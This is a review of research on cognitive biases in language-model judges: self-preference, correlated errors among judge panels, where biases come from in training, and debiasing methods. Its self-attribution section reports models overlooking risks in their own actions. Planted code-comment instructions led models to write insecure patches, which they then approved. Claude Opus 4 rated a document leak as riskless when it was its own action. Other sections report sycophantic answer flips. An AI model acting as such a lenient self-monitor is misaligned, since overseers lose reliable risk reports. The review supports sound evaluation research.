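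Claims about what most people preferred biased five of the eight decision models but none of the 2026 language models. Two of the affected decision models, both built on Qwen3.8-27B, changed 26% and 27% of their verdicts beyond chance, while Qwen3.8-27B itself changed 6%. Models that resist a supposed majority may still defer to a supposed expert, since Brown's note described a review of the specific work, which is a better reason to defer than popularity.

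Asking a decision model for a verdict in both orders and averaging the probabilities removes position bias by design, but takes twice as many model calls. Biases from length and tone have no similarly simple fix. Rewriting the better answer in an emotional tone reduced the typical decision model's accuracy from 99% to 42%, and tone also biased the 2026 language models.

In direct comparisons, neither human nor AI graders are consistently more biased. Lukassen and colleagues cite a 2023 study in which AI judges preferred longer answers more than people did, and a 2024 study in which fake references and rich formatting swayed both. Tapwal and colleagues cite research in which AI judges marked answers down for expressing uncertainty but people did not. An expert's prestige may influence models less than it influences people. In *Assessing Cognitive Biases in LLMs for Judicial Decision Support*,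 Liu (2026) asked four models to rate the likelihood of a death sentence on a 10-point scale. Changing an expert witness's university moved their ratings by 0.1 to 0.6 points, compared with 1.5 in earlier research on people. Liu ran each prompt only ten times per model, so this is weak evidence.

Lukassen and colleagues found that some emotional rewrites of answers changed nearly every language model's verdict, while others changed almost none. Human grades for the same rewritten answers would help to interpret this effect of tone. If people also rejected the answers that nearly every model marked down, the rewriting had probably made those answers worse, and the models would have been right to mark them down.

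## Favouring one's own work and similar models

AI judges often grade work produced by the same model or a closely related one. A coding agent may review its own changes before submitting them, and a developer may use one version of a model to grade the next. People tend to judge their own choices and people like themselves leniently, but the evidence is much stronger for some of these tendencies than for others.

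### How well the human effects hold up

People often remember an option as better than it was because they chose it. In *Misremembrance of Options Past* (2000), Mather, Shafir and Johnson had students choose between two job candidates, blind dates or roommates, each with good and bad features. The students later saw the features again, mixed with new ones, and said which option each had belonged to. Their answers favoured the option they had chosen by 0.22 to 0.44 standard deviations, mainly because they credited it with more of the good features.

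Lind, Visentini and colleagues (2017), in *Choice-Supportive Misremembering*, reviewed about a dozen publications on the subject. They found solid evidence that people assign features to the wrong option in recognition tests like this one, but much weaker evidence for other distortions, such as forgetting the chosen option's faults. The bias seems to depend on which option people believe they chose. In *Remembering chosen and assigned options*, Mather's team found no such bias for options that had been assigned to people. In *Memory attributions for choices*, Henkel and Mather told some participants that they had chosen an option they had actually rejected, and their memories then favoured that option.

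Choosing may also change how much people like things. In the usual experiment, people rate some items, choose between two that they rated about equally, and rate them again. The chosen item's rating tends to rise and the rejected item's tends to fall. *How Choice Affects and Reflects Preferences* (Chen and Risen, 2010) points out that this can happen even if choosing has no effect, because the choice reveals a preference that the first, noisy ratings missed. *Choice changes preferences, not merely reflects them* (Enisman, Shpitzer and Kleiman) combined experiments that avoid this problem and concluded that the effect is real.

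The evidence on commitment is weaker. According to cognitive dissonance theory, people who freely agree to argue against their own view should shift towards the position they argued. In *A Multilab Replication of the Induced-Compliance Paradigm of Cognitive Dissonance* (2024), Vaidis, Sleegers and colleagues found that people who wrote an essay against their own view changed their attitudes more than people who wrote a neutral one. But the amount of choice they had about writing it made no significant difference, although free choice is supposed to create the commitment. Barry Staw's 1976 work on escalation, in which people put more money into a failing project because they started it, is closer to the case of a model reviewing its own code, but neither Many Labs project tested that effect.

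Neither project tested favouritism towards one's own group. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) cites a natural experiment in which recruiters preferred applicants with knowledge and skills similar to their own. This isn't necessarily a bias, since recruiters may be better at recognising good work in their own field.

### Familiar text or better text?

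A model may prefer its own answer because the text is familiar, because the answer is better, or because the conversation presents it as the model's own. Many early studies could not separate these causes.

The argument that models favour their own text because it is familiar began with two findings from 2024. Arjun Panickssery and colleagues reported that models' ability to recognise their own text correlated with a preference for it. Koki Wataoka and colleagues traced the preference to models giving higher scores to text they can easily predict, which usually includes their own.

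Awuni, Achenie and colleagues (2026), in *Who Judges Matters*, show how easily differences in answer quality can distort measurements of this bias. Judges from four families of older open models compared answers from those families, though no judge saw its own answers. The Qwen judge gave its own family a win rate of 62.0% (counting ties as half a win) and the other families an average of 46.0%, so it seemed to favour its own family by 16 points. The Yi judge gave its own family 49.7% and the others 50.1%, so it seemed unbiased.

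But Qwen's answers were the best of the four and Yi's were the worst, so favouritism has to be measured by comparing different judges' scores for the same answers. The other three judges gave Qwen an average of 54.4% and Yi 42.1%. The Qwen and Yi judges each scored their own family 7.6 points higher than that. Across all four families, judges favoured their own by an average of 6.7 points.

Familiarity may explain much of this preference. On average, the judges assigned about twice as much probability to each token of an answer from their own model family as to each token of an answer from another family. Adjusting for this reduced the estimated preference by 61%. The adjustment is statistical, so it doesn't show that making a text more or less familiar would change the verdict.

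Difficult questions can also make a model appear to favour its own work. A model that got a question wrong may be unable to tell which of two answers is right, and will sometimes pick its own by chance. Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, therefore compared how often a judge preferred its own wrong answer with how often it preferred another model's wrong answer to the same question. On a reading test, Llama 3.1 8B gave its own wrong answers an average preference of 33.5%, compared with about 41% for other models' wrong answers, so the 33.5% is not evidence of self-preference.

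Roytburg and colleagues repeated four earlier studies with this comparison. On average, uncertainty accounted for 89.6% of the measured self-preference, and about half of the results were no longer significant. Some bias remained. On open-ended questions, for example, Gemma 2 9B preferred its own inferior answers 43.5% of the time, but preferred other models' inferior answers only about 21% of the time.

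### The same action in a new conversation

Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Attribution Bias*, had models rate the same action in different contexts, so neither the action's quality nor its style could explain a difference in the ratings. In the baseline, the action appeared in a user's message in a new conversation. In the other conditions, the model rated the action in the same response that produced it, or in its next turn. They tested ten models on coding and computer-use tasks.

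In one experiment, GPT-5 wrote patches for real software problems and rated how likely each was to be correct. Automatic tests then determined which patches worked. The researchers used the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) to measure how well the ratings separated working patches from broken ones. The AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen working patch is rated higher than a randomly chosen broken one, counting ties as half. Perfect ratings score 1 and random ones 0.5.

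GPT-5's AUROC was 0.99 in a new conversation, 0.92 in the next turn and 0.89 in the same response. It ranked a broken patch above a working one about 11% of the time in the same response, compared with 1% in a new conversation. The AUROC fell because the ratings of broken patches rose more than those of working ones. Raising every rating by the same amount would not have changed it.

Models also tended to rate their own actions as less risky. The researchers planted instructions in code comments that led models to write insecure patches. In one setting, a model was five times as likely to approve such a patch when it appeared as the model's own work. In a simulation with company emails, Claude Opus 4 sometimes rated the risk of a real leak of confidential documents 9 or 10 out of 10 in a new conversation, but 0 when the leak appeared as its own action. Reversals in the other direction were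 five to ten times rarer.

Simply stating who wrote a patch had little effect on its rating. Average ratings for a given model usually stayed within half a point on the 10-point scale whether the prompt named the model itself, another model or nobody as the author. Giving Claude Sonnet 4 more room to reason did not consistently reduce the bias.

When Claude Sonnet 4 rated GPT-5's patches, its AUROC was 0.99 even when the conversation presented them as Sonnet's own. A developer who tested Sonnet on a fixed set of other models' actions would therefore conclude that the format made no difference. If Sonnet then monitored its own actions, it might miss many more problems than the developer expected. A realistic test of self-monitoring needs actions that the model has just produced. Presenting each action in a new conversation avoids most of this bias, at least in short tasks like these; Khullar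 and colleagues did not test long agent runs.

### What a label does by itself

In *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026) removed writing style from the comparison. Ten recent models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, each chose 20 story elements from a list of 200 ready-made sentences. The models then rated their own and one another's selections on a 7-point scale.

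Without labels, seven of the ten models gave their own selections higher average scores. Kimi K2.6 had the largest gap, 1.09 points, but nearly all the other judges also rated its selections highly. The average self-preference was almost zero once the researchers adjusted for the quality of the selections and the strictness of the judges, and excluded two judges that gave nearly everything the same scores.

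The researchers then labelled selections of similar quality as "your own selection" or the work of "another language model", sometimes falsely. Scores were 0.43 points higher under the "own" label than under the "other" label, regardless of which model had made the selection. Six of the ten judges raised scores under the "own" label and lowered them under the "other" label. Claude Opus 4.7 and DeepSeek V4 Pro only raised scores under the "own" label, and GPT-5.5 only lowered them under the "other" label. Llama 4 Maverick lowered scores under both labels, but less under the "own" label.

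This effect is similar in size to the effect of stated authorship that Khullar and colleagues found. A shift of 0.43 points is about 7% of the range of a scale from 1 to 7, and half a point is 5% of a scale from 0 to 10. The effect looked weak in the coding experiments because the conversation had a much larger effect. Labels may also matter more for stories than for insecure code. When Chae and colleagues repeated their experiment with research proposals, the "own" label raised overall scores by only 0.2 points on a 10-point scale and lowered feasibility scores.

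The studies also differ on whether the real author matters. The real author made no difference to the label effect, but the effect of the conversation on code ratings was often much smaller when another model had written the code. This may be because a model can recognise many of its own decisions in a patch it wrote, but has little to recognise in a list of ready-made sentences.

Apparent authorship can even make a judge harsher. In another test, Khullar and colleagues told models that they had written essays that were not theirs. In the paper's ranking of the models, seven of ten rated the essays as more harmful on average, by up to 2.4 points, although the paper's text describes shifts towards more favourable ratings as more common. Together, the two studies suggest that labels have a small effect whose direction varies with the task, while reviewing one's own work in the same conversation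 can have a much larger and usually favourable effect. Testing labels and conversation formats on the same material would show how far the two effects overlap.

### Errors shared with the system being graded

Using a different model as the judge prevents it from grading its own work, but the two models may still make the same mistakes. Goel and colleagues had nine judges decide, without an answer key, whether other models' answers to difficult questions were right. They also measured how similar each judge was to each model:

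similarity = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

Observed agreement is the probability that the two models choose the same option, and expected agreement is the probability that two independent models of the same accuracy would do so. A score of 0 means the two models agree no more often than by chance.

All nine judges gave higher scores to models more similar to themselves, even after the researchers adjusted for accuracy (partial correlations of 0.35 to 0.65). For example, Qwen2.5-72B marked 71% of the answers from its smaller relative Qwen2.5-7B as correct, but only 67% of those from Llama-3.1-70B. On a multiple-choice version of the questions, however, Llama-3.1-70B scored 51% and Qwen2.5-7B scored 41%.

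This can happen without any preference for similar models, because a judge that gets a question wrong will accept the same wrong answer from any model. Suppose a judge answers 80% of the questions correctly and marks an answer as correct whenever it matches its own. Suppose also that when the judge and another model are both wrong, they give the same answer 60% of the time. If a weaker model gets 60% of the questions right, all of which the judge also gets right, the judge will put its accuracy at 60% + 0.6 × 20%, or 72%, which is 12 points too high. If a stronger model gets 90% right, including everything the judge gets right, the judge will put its accuracy at 80% + 0.6 × 10%, or 86%, which is 4 points too low.

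*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) found this pattern in real judges, which overrated weaker models most when those models came from the judge's own company. The 60% in the example also comes from this paper. It is how often, on average, two models on a 71-model leaderboard gave the same wrong answer when both got a question wrong, compared with 33% if they had picked wrong answers at random.

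More capable models seem to share more of their errors. Goel and colleagues sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy, compared models from different developers within each group, and found that similarity rose with accuracy. Kim and colleagues found the same in three datasets, even after adjusting for shared developers.

### When a majority vote doesn't help

Suppose three judges are each right 80% of the time and make their errors independently. The majority is right if all three are right or exactly two are:

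0.8³ + 3 × 0.8² × 0.2 = 0.512 + 0.384 = 89.6%

If the judges share every error, the majority is right 80% of the time, the same as a single judge. If they make the same judgments on a random half of the cases and judge the rest independently, the majority is right 84.8% of the time.

Shared errors also make agreement less informative. If three judges are each right 80% of the time and their errors are independent, they are right in 0.512 / (0.512 + 0.008), or 98.5%, of the cases where they all agree. Judges with the same accuracy that share every error always agree, and are still wrong 20% of the time.

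A common way to express the loss is the effective number of independent judges:

effective number = n / (1 + (n − 1) × r)

where n is the number of judges and r is the average correlation between their errors. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, tested GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 on choosing the better of two answers. The three averaged 92% accuracy, and their error correlation was 0.56, so they were worth only about 1.4 independent judges. Their majority was right 93.3% of the time. Three independent judges with 92% accuracy would have reached 98.2%.

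Some of this correlation could come from mistakes in the reference labels, because good judges that all give the right answer to a mislabelled question appear to share an error. If 3% of the labels were wrong, two otherwise independent judges that each disagreed with 8% of the labels would have an error correlation of about 0.36. When the researchers changed labels at random, their estimate for ten weaker judges changed little, but those judges made so many real errors that a few wrong labels would hardly matter.

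In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) found a similar problem in nine models from seven families. The models judged whether one sentence follows from another, or which of two explanations is more plausible, and Kohli treated the majority view of 100 people as the correct answer. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that when models got a legal question wrong, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average.

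| Panel | Best single model | Majority vote | Effective number of judges |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kohli, whether one sentence follows from another (MNLI) | 71.8% | 72.0% | 2.18 |
| Kohli, the same task with other sentences (SNLI) | 84.2% | 77.7% | 2.35 |
| Kohli, choosing an explanation (AlphaNLI) | 91.2% | 88.7% | 2.48 |
| *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?*, 15 models | 90.5% | 84.3% | Not given |

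The comparison with the best model slightly understates the panels' value, because a developer needs some questions with known answers to find out which model is best. On the MNLI questions, the average judge was right 67.5% of the time, so voting was 4.5 percentage points more accurate than picking a judge at random. If the judges had the same error rates but made their errors independently, voting would have been right about 94% of the time.

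Choosing judges from different companies doesn't solve the problem. Hossain and colleagues found that the errors of leading models from different companies were about as correlated (0.42) as those of three Gemini models (0.40). Adding five weaker open models to six leading ones raised the effective number of judges from 1.9 to 3.8, but the majority vote of all eleven was right 91.5% of the time, less often than the three best models alone.

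Different models may also make similar errors when forecasting, which would limit the benefit of averaging their forecasts. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports an average correlation of 0.77 between the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions, and cites typical figures of 0.1 to 0.3 for people. However, the human figures come from other research, and the correlation depends heavily on the questions, because almost every forecaster is wrong in the same direction when something unlikely happens.

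A human reviewer helps if people and models make different errors. On 51 of the 1,000 MNLI questions, all nine of Kohli's judges disagreed with the majority of people. If the judges' errors were independent, fewer than one such case would be expected. People could have caught those errors, but the experiment could not reveal errors that models share with most people, because it counted the majority's answer as correct. A judge swayed by wording in the same way as its human reviewers will look accurate on any test that uses their opinions as the standard. Finding such errors requires questions whose answers don't depend on opinion, such as whether a program passes its tests.

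## Where the biases come from and what reduces them

A model and a person can make the same error for unrelated reasons, and the remedy depends on the cause. Better training text might prevent an error that models learn from human writing, but it would do little about one that they learn from people's ratings of their answers.

### How to tell whether a bias is inherited

If models inherited a bias from people, it should at least go in the same direction in both. A matching direction is weak evidence of inheritance on its own, because there are only two directions and they will often match by chance. The evidence is stronger if the same conditions strengthen or weaken the bias in both people and models. Omission bias fits this pattern poorly, since models favoured inaction more than people did in moral dilemmas but almost never refused the vaccine that many people refuse. Anchoring fits it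 better, though some models also shift toward a number that the prompt merely mentions, which people in Many Labs 2 did not do.

The bias should also be present before fine-tuning, when a model has learned from human text but not yet from example answers or ratings. Failing to find it at that stage is weaker evidence than finding it, because a pretrained model may not treat the prompt as a question to answer. For example, a model that always picks the last option can look unbiased without having compared the options.

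Even a bias that met all these conditions could come from psychology textbooks rather than ordinary writing. The most direct test would be to pretrain copies of the same model on different collections of text and then fine-tune them identically. *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning* rejects this as too expensive, and researchers have mostly worked with existing pretrained models.

### Biases that appear after instruction tuning

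*Instructed to Bias* (Itzhak, Stanovsky and colleagues, 2023) compared pretrained models with fine-tuned versions. One of its tests was for the certainty effect, which Kahneman and Tversky described in 1979. People choose between an 80% chance of $4,000 and a sure $3,000, and then between a 20% chance of $4,000 and a 25% chance of $3,000. The second question divides both probabilities by four, so under expected utility theory a person should prefer the same prize in both. Many people take the sure $3,000 in the first question and the chance of $4,000 in the second. The bias score is the share of answers that choose the $3,000 when it is certain minus the share that choose it when it is not.

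To measure belief bias, the researchers compared arguments about real things with arguments of the same form about invented ones, such as "all zint are thade". The score is how much more often the model judged an argument correctly when going by whether its conclusion was believable would give the right answer.

| Model | Fine-tuning | Certainty effect | Belief bias, valid arguments | Belief bias, invalid arguments |
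|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 (DaVinci) | None | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.04 |
| DaVinci-002 | Instructions | 0.24 | 0.19 | 0.55 |
| DaVinci-003 | Instructions and human feedback | 0.67 | 0.21 | 0.65 |
| T5 | None | 0.09 | −0.03 | 0.03 |
| Flan-T5 | Instructions | 0.17 | 0.50 | 0.39 |
| Mistral 7B | None | 0.03 | 0.01 | 0.05 |
| Mistral 7B Instruct | Instructions | 0.29 | 0.26 | 0.31 |

Every score in the table rose after fine-tuning. Results were mixed for a third bias, the decoy effect, in which adding a clearly inferior product makes a similar but better one more popular.

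The pretrained models may have scored low partly because they misunderstood the task. In the decoy test, for example, DaVinci chose the last option almost every time. Mistral 7B's certainty score rose from 0.03 to 0.31 when the prompt included a few examples, as high as the fine-tuned version's score without them. Mistral must therefore have had some of that bias before fine-tuning. The other pretrained models' scores stayed low even with examples.

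### Exchanging the fine-tuning data

In 2025, three of the same four researchers published *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning*, which tried to separate the effects of pretraining and fine-tuning. They fine-tuned two pretrained models, OLMo-7B and T5-11B, on each of two instruction datasets, Tulu-2 and Flan. They ran each combination three times with different random seeds, which change details such as the order of the examples. They scored every resulting model on 32 biases, 30 of them from Malberg and colleagues' benchmark.

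The distance between two versions' lists of 32 scores shows how much their biases differ. The average distance was 1.18 between versions of the same pretrained model and 1.33 between versions of different ones. It was 1.24 between versions that shared an instruction dataset and 1.28 between versions that didn't. Pretraining therefore mattered more than instruction data, although versions of different pretrained models were only about 12% further apart than versions of the same one.

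OLMo and T5 also differ in size and architecture, so their pretraining data may not explain the whole effect. The same pattern appeared in versions of Llama 2 7B and Mistral 7B that other developers had fine-tuned. The main experiment swapped only instruction data, so it provides little evidence about the effect of human ratings.

The results for belief bias help reconcile the two studies. On valid arguments, neither pretrained model showed much bias (0.04 for OLMo and −0.03 for T5). After their original fine-tuning, OLMo scored −0.32 and T5 scored 0.50. When the researchers swapped the two models' fine-tuning data, most OLMo versions stayed negative and most T5 versions stayed positive. Fine-tuning made the bias visible, but its direction seems to have depended on the pretrained model. OLMo's bias was the opposite of the human one, so a bias can depend on pretraining without being inherited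 from people.

Chance also affects the scores. The researchers averaged the scores from their three seeds, and these averages correlated with the original fine-tuned models' scores at only 0.49 for OLMo and 0.59 for T5. Results from a single fine-tuned model are therefore weak evidence about a training method.

### Newer evidence from 2026

The case for fine-tuning is much stronger for sycophancy and similar habits. In *How Does Alignment Tuning Shape Representations of Sycophancy and Related Cue-Induced Biases*, Gupta, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave models multiple-choice questions with misleading cues, such as a user's stated belief that the answer is C or a fake earlier reply from the model. They counted a flip when the model answered correctly without the cue but chose the cue's answer with it.

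Llama 3.1 8B flipped 11 times before fine-tuning and about 5,950 times after. Flips rose from 62 to about 5,220 in Gemma 2 9B, from 95 to 5,630 in Mistral 7B and from 280 to 7,150 in OLMo 2 7B. These are raw counts, and a pretrained model that gets fewer questions right has fewer chances to flip, but that is unlikely to explain such large differences.

Qwen 2.5 7B was the exception, with 5,580 flips before fine-tuning and about 3,680 after. Its developers had used earlier fine-tuned models to filter its pretraining text and write some of it. This may have passed on the tendency to flip, but Gupta and colleagues could not test this. As more pretraining text comes from chatbots, finding a bias before fine-tuning will become weaker evidence that it came from people.

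*It's the humans, not the data* (2026) also points to fine-tuning as a source of bias. It compares seven pretrained models with their chat versions and finds that geopolitical bias arises after pretraining.

Vo, Dang and colleagues (2026), in *Deep and shallow biases in language models*, found that the origin of a model's preference for a particular answer is related to how well the preference persists when the question is reworded. These preferences are not judgment biases, because no answer is wrong. For example, when asked for a random popular butterfly, a version of Olmo 3 7B always output "Monarch". The researchers called such a preference deep if it usually persisted when they reworded the question, such as by asking which butterfly to print on a birthday invitation, and shallow if it didn't.

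Deep preferences, which stay stable when a question is reworded, appeared on 9.8% of 4,442 prompts in the pretrained model and 12.6% after all its fine-tuning. Shallow preferences, which depend on the wording, rose from 8.0% to 38.9%. Testing with a single wording would therefore exaggerate how much fine-tuning changes a model's stable preferences. If judgment biases behave the same way, some that seem to appear after fine-tuning may depend on how the question is worded.

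Vo and colleagues also report that deep preferences are harder to remove, because further training to make the answers more varied cut them by 4.5 percentage points and shallow ones by 10.3. But the training removed about two-fifths of each kind if the cuts started from the levels after the first stage of fine-tuning (10.8% for deep preferences and 25.0% for shallow ones).

### Which explanation fits which bias?

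The simplest explanation for these biases is that models imitate errors in human text. GPT-3's wrong answer to the Linda problem fits this explanation well, and *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning* cites the study that reported it as evidence of bias in a pretrained model. Human-like answers to the famous questions from 1979 also fit, although the model may be imitating a report of what people chose. Imitation does not explain reversals well.

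A second possibility is that raters reward human-like answers. This could explain sycophancy, and perhaps also the tendencies to favour inaction and to answer "no", which Cheung and colleagues found in a chatbot version of Llama but not in the pretrained version. It doesn't explain why Flan-T5 became more biased after training on a collection of language tasks, since that training used no human feedback.

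The raters' influence is also hard to separate from that of pretraining. Developers usually train a reward model to predict which answers people will prefer, then use its scores to train the chatbot. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (2026) reports that reward models built on Llama favour words related to agency (roughly, achievement and control), while those built on Gemma favour words related to communion (roughly, warmth and connection). These differences were already present in the underlying models. A chatbot's seemingly human preferences may therefore come partly from the reward model's pretraining.

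Fine-tuning may instead teach models textbook rationality, sometimes too strongly. This would explain why many models abandon projects more readily after a large past expense, and why Jhang's models overcorrected for hindsight. It could also explain why Jev always solved the original Linda problem but always failed the edited version. But framing effects are also a textbook error, and recent models still show them.

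Finally, models and people may take similar shortcuts because both have limited capacity to work through a problem. Errors on base-rate problems fit this explanation, since they nearly disappeared when Jhang had models work through the steps. Framing effects on ratings and recommendations fit it less well, because those tasks often involve nothing to calculate.

Liu, Chen and Zhong (2025), in *Large Language Newsvendor*, attribute errors in ordering stock to such limits. Suppose a shop pays $3 for an item and sells it for $12. Each missed sale costs $9 in profit and each unsold item costs $3, so the shop should order enough to have a 9 / (9 + 3), or 75%, chance of meeting demand. People tend to order too little when margins are high, as here, and too much when they are low.

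GPT-4 made the same errors and was up to 70% further from the best order than people were. Because the biases persisted when the prompt gave the correct formula, Liu and colleagues conclude that they stem from the models' architecture. But GPT-4o came close to the best order, so an architectural limit can't apply to all language models. Also, a model that fails to apply a formula may still be able to apply it.

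These explanations can all be true at once. For most biases, researchers have not tested the same model before and after each stage of training, so we can't tell how much each cause contributes.

### Warnings, reasoning and extra estimates

Debiasing instructions reduce some biases but not others. In *CogBias*, Huang and colleagues tested such instructions on GPT-4o-mini, Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen 2.5 72B. The instructions made choices depend much less on the position of the options, an improvement of 40.5 points on a 100-point measure. But on judgment biases such as anchoring and sunk costs, the share of answers that matched the unbiased version fell by 4.4 points. This may be because a model can ignore an option's position without estimating anything, but to correct for an anchor it has to estimate how far the anchor moved its answer.

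Telling models to act as rational investors only slightly increased how often they answered rationally, and longer reasoning did not reliably reduce the biases that Kraishan tested. Reasoning helps much more when the answer can be calculated. For AI judges with tools, an instruction not to defer to earlier reviews prevented many errors but also many useful corrections.

Restating the numbers in the prompt takes little enough effort to be worth testing against anchoring, but a developer shouldn't rely on it. Kraishan found a small reduction, about 9% of the average anchoring score, and DeepSeek-V3's score rose.

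Studies have found that averaging two or more guesses from the same person can improve accuracy. But asking models for several estimates in one answer increased their errors on base-rate problems, especially when they also had to give weights. *Multi-Estimate Elicitation Does Not Uniformly Debias Language Model Judgments* reports that asking for weights also worsened framing effects, widening the gap between answers to positively and negatively framed questions by 3.9 percentage points. Using the weights to average the estimates changed the gap by less than 0.1 points.

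### Changing internal activations

Researchers can also intervene inside a model. As it processes a prompt, each layer produces a long list of numbers called activations. Huang and colleagues recorded these for prompts that encouraged a mental shortcut and for otherwise similar prompts that discouraged it. The average difference gave them a direction v, which they subtracted while the model answered:

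new activations = old activations − α × v

Here α sets the strength of the change. This method is called steering. With the best settings, it reduced the bias score by 26% to 32% in Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen 2.5 72B.

However, random directions worked nearly as well, reducing bias by only 1.6% less. Most of the benefit therefore seems to come from disturbing the model in almost any direction, not from finding and removing the bias. Steering against judgment biases also lowered Qwen's average score on 25 other benchmarks by 19.0 percentage points, although Llama's fell by less than one point.

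Steering looks more specific for misleading cues. Gupta and colleagues corrected 7% to 20% of flipped answers with directions extracted from the models, compared with less than 5% with random directions of the same strength. They chose strengths that left at least 90% of correct answers correct. Most flips still remained, and the method requires access to a model's internals, which users of commercial models usually don't have.

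### Why withholding differs from asking a model to ignore

An instruction to ignore something leaves it in the prompt. The model must then work out how it would have answered without it. If the information shifts the answer by b and the model corrects by c, then:

final answer = answer without the information + b − c

The bias disappears only if the model's correction is exactly as large as the bias the information introduces. A smaller correction leaves some bias, and a larger one reverses it. Withholding the information prevents the bias, so the model has nothing to correct.

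Christian and Mazor (2026), in *Self-Blinding and Counterfactual Self-Simulation Mitigate Biases and Sycophancy in Large Language Models*, measured how far off this correction can be. They adapted 65 decisions about people from an existing dataset, such as whether to approve a loan, and varied the person's race and gender. For comparison, they removed those details and asked again. The table shows, in logits, how far answers were on average from the same model's answer without the details. A logit is the natural logarithm of the odds of answering "yes".

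| Prompt that includes race and gender | Qwen 2.5 7B | GPT-4.1 |
|---|---|---|
| No further instruction | 1.34 | 3.85 |
| Do not discriminate | 2.48 | 4.85 |
| Ignore race and gender | 2.49 | 4.64 |
| Answer as if you did not know them | 5.46 | 9.24 |
| Consider only an edited copy that follows the original | 3.81 | 7.25 |

A difference of 3.85 multiplies or divides the odds by about 47, but the answer may stay the same if the model was already nearly certain. Every instruction moved the models further from the answers they gave without the details. The instructions did reduce some average differences between groups, so a developer who checked only those averages could have thought the instructions worked.

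Corrections can also overshoot. In another test, the models took sides in 60 disputes between a user and someone else. GPT-4.1 favoured a position by 9.34 logits more when it belonged to the user. When told not to be sycophantic, it favoured the other party's position by 5.94 logits more than the user's. People also have trouble setting aside what they know, as hindsight bias shows. Christian and Mazor cite research in which people could not fully feign ignorance even when offered money.

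Unlike a person, a model can send the question to a copy of itself that has never seen the information. Christian and Mazor gave the models a tool for this, but even when told to disregard race and gender, the models used it in at most 35% of cases. Qwen also left gendered pronouns in most of its requests. Both models usually adopted a properly blinded answer when given one, but in the disputes GPT-4.1 did so more often when the answer favoured the user (83% against 76%). It therefore seems safer to have ordinary software remove the information and to let the blinded copy make the final decision.

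Withholding information works best when the information is irrelevant and easy to separate, such as an earlier score or the name of an answer's author. It can't remove what a model learned in training, and in cases of omission bias there is often no misleading detail to delete. A statement has to be worded somehow, so the closest alternative to withholding its framing is to convert every statement to a standard format. Hiding an expert's opinion also prevents the model from using it when the expert is right.

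### When the user's own message is biased

Most of the tests described so far ask a model a single question in a new conversation. In *Conditional Cognitive Biases in LLMs*, Weerasekara, Kamarthi and Isaacs (August 2026) tested how models answer after a user says something biased. They covered nine biases in eight models from 2024 or earlier. The models answered each question with no earlier message, after a neutral message, and after a message that expressed a bias. Comparing answers after the neutral and biased messages separates the effect of the bias from the effect of having any earlier message.

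The table shows the average size of the bias score, ignoring its sign, in four of the models.

| Model | No earlier message | Neutral message | Biased message |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.350 | 0.436 | 0.401 |
| GPT-4o | 0.378 | 0.397 | 0.378 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.433 | 0.458 | 0.467 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 0.393 | 0.293 | 0.330 |

Biased messages raised the score above its starting level in six of the eight models, but neutral messages raised it in seven, usually by more. In Llama 3.1 8B, for example, the neutral message raised the score by 0.086, and making the message biased lowered it by 0.035. Weerasekara and colleagues suggest that an obvious bias triggers resistance that the models learned in fine-tuning.

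A user's message that showed one bias, such as loss aversion, was no more likely to increase that bias in the model than a message that showed a different one. The planning fallacy, the tendency to underestimate how long a task will take, was the only bias that tended to increase in all eight models, whichever bias the message expressed.

These results are hard to interpret because the scores are unsigned. Random answers score high on Malberg and colleagues' formula, so an earlier message could raise the score just by making answers less consistent. The paper's appendix also describes a different scoring rule. Signed scores would show whether the answers moved in the human direction or became more erratic. Either way, a bias score from an isolated question may not predict how a model will answer mid-conversation.
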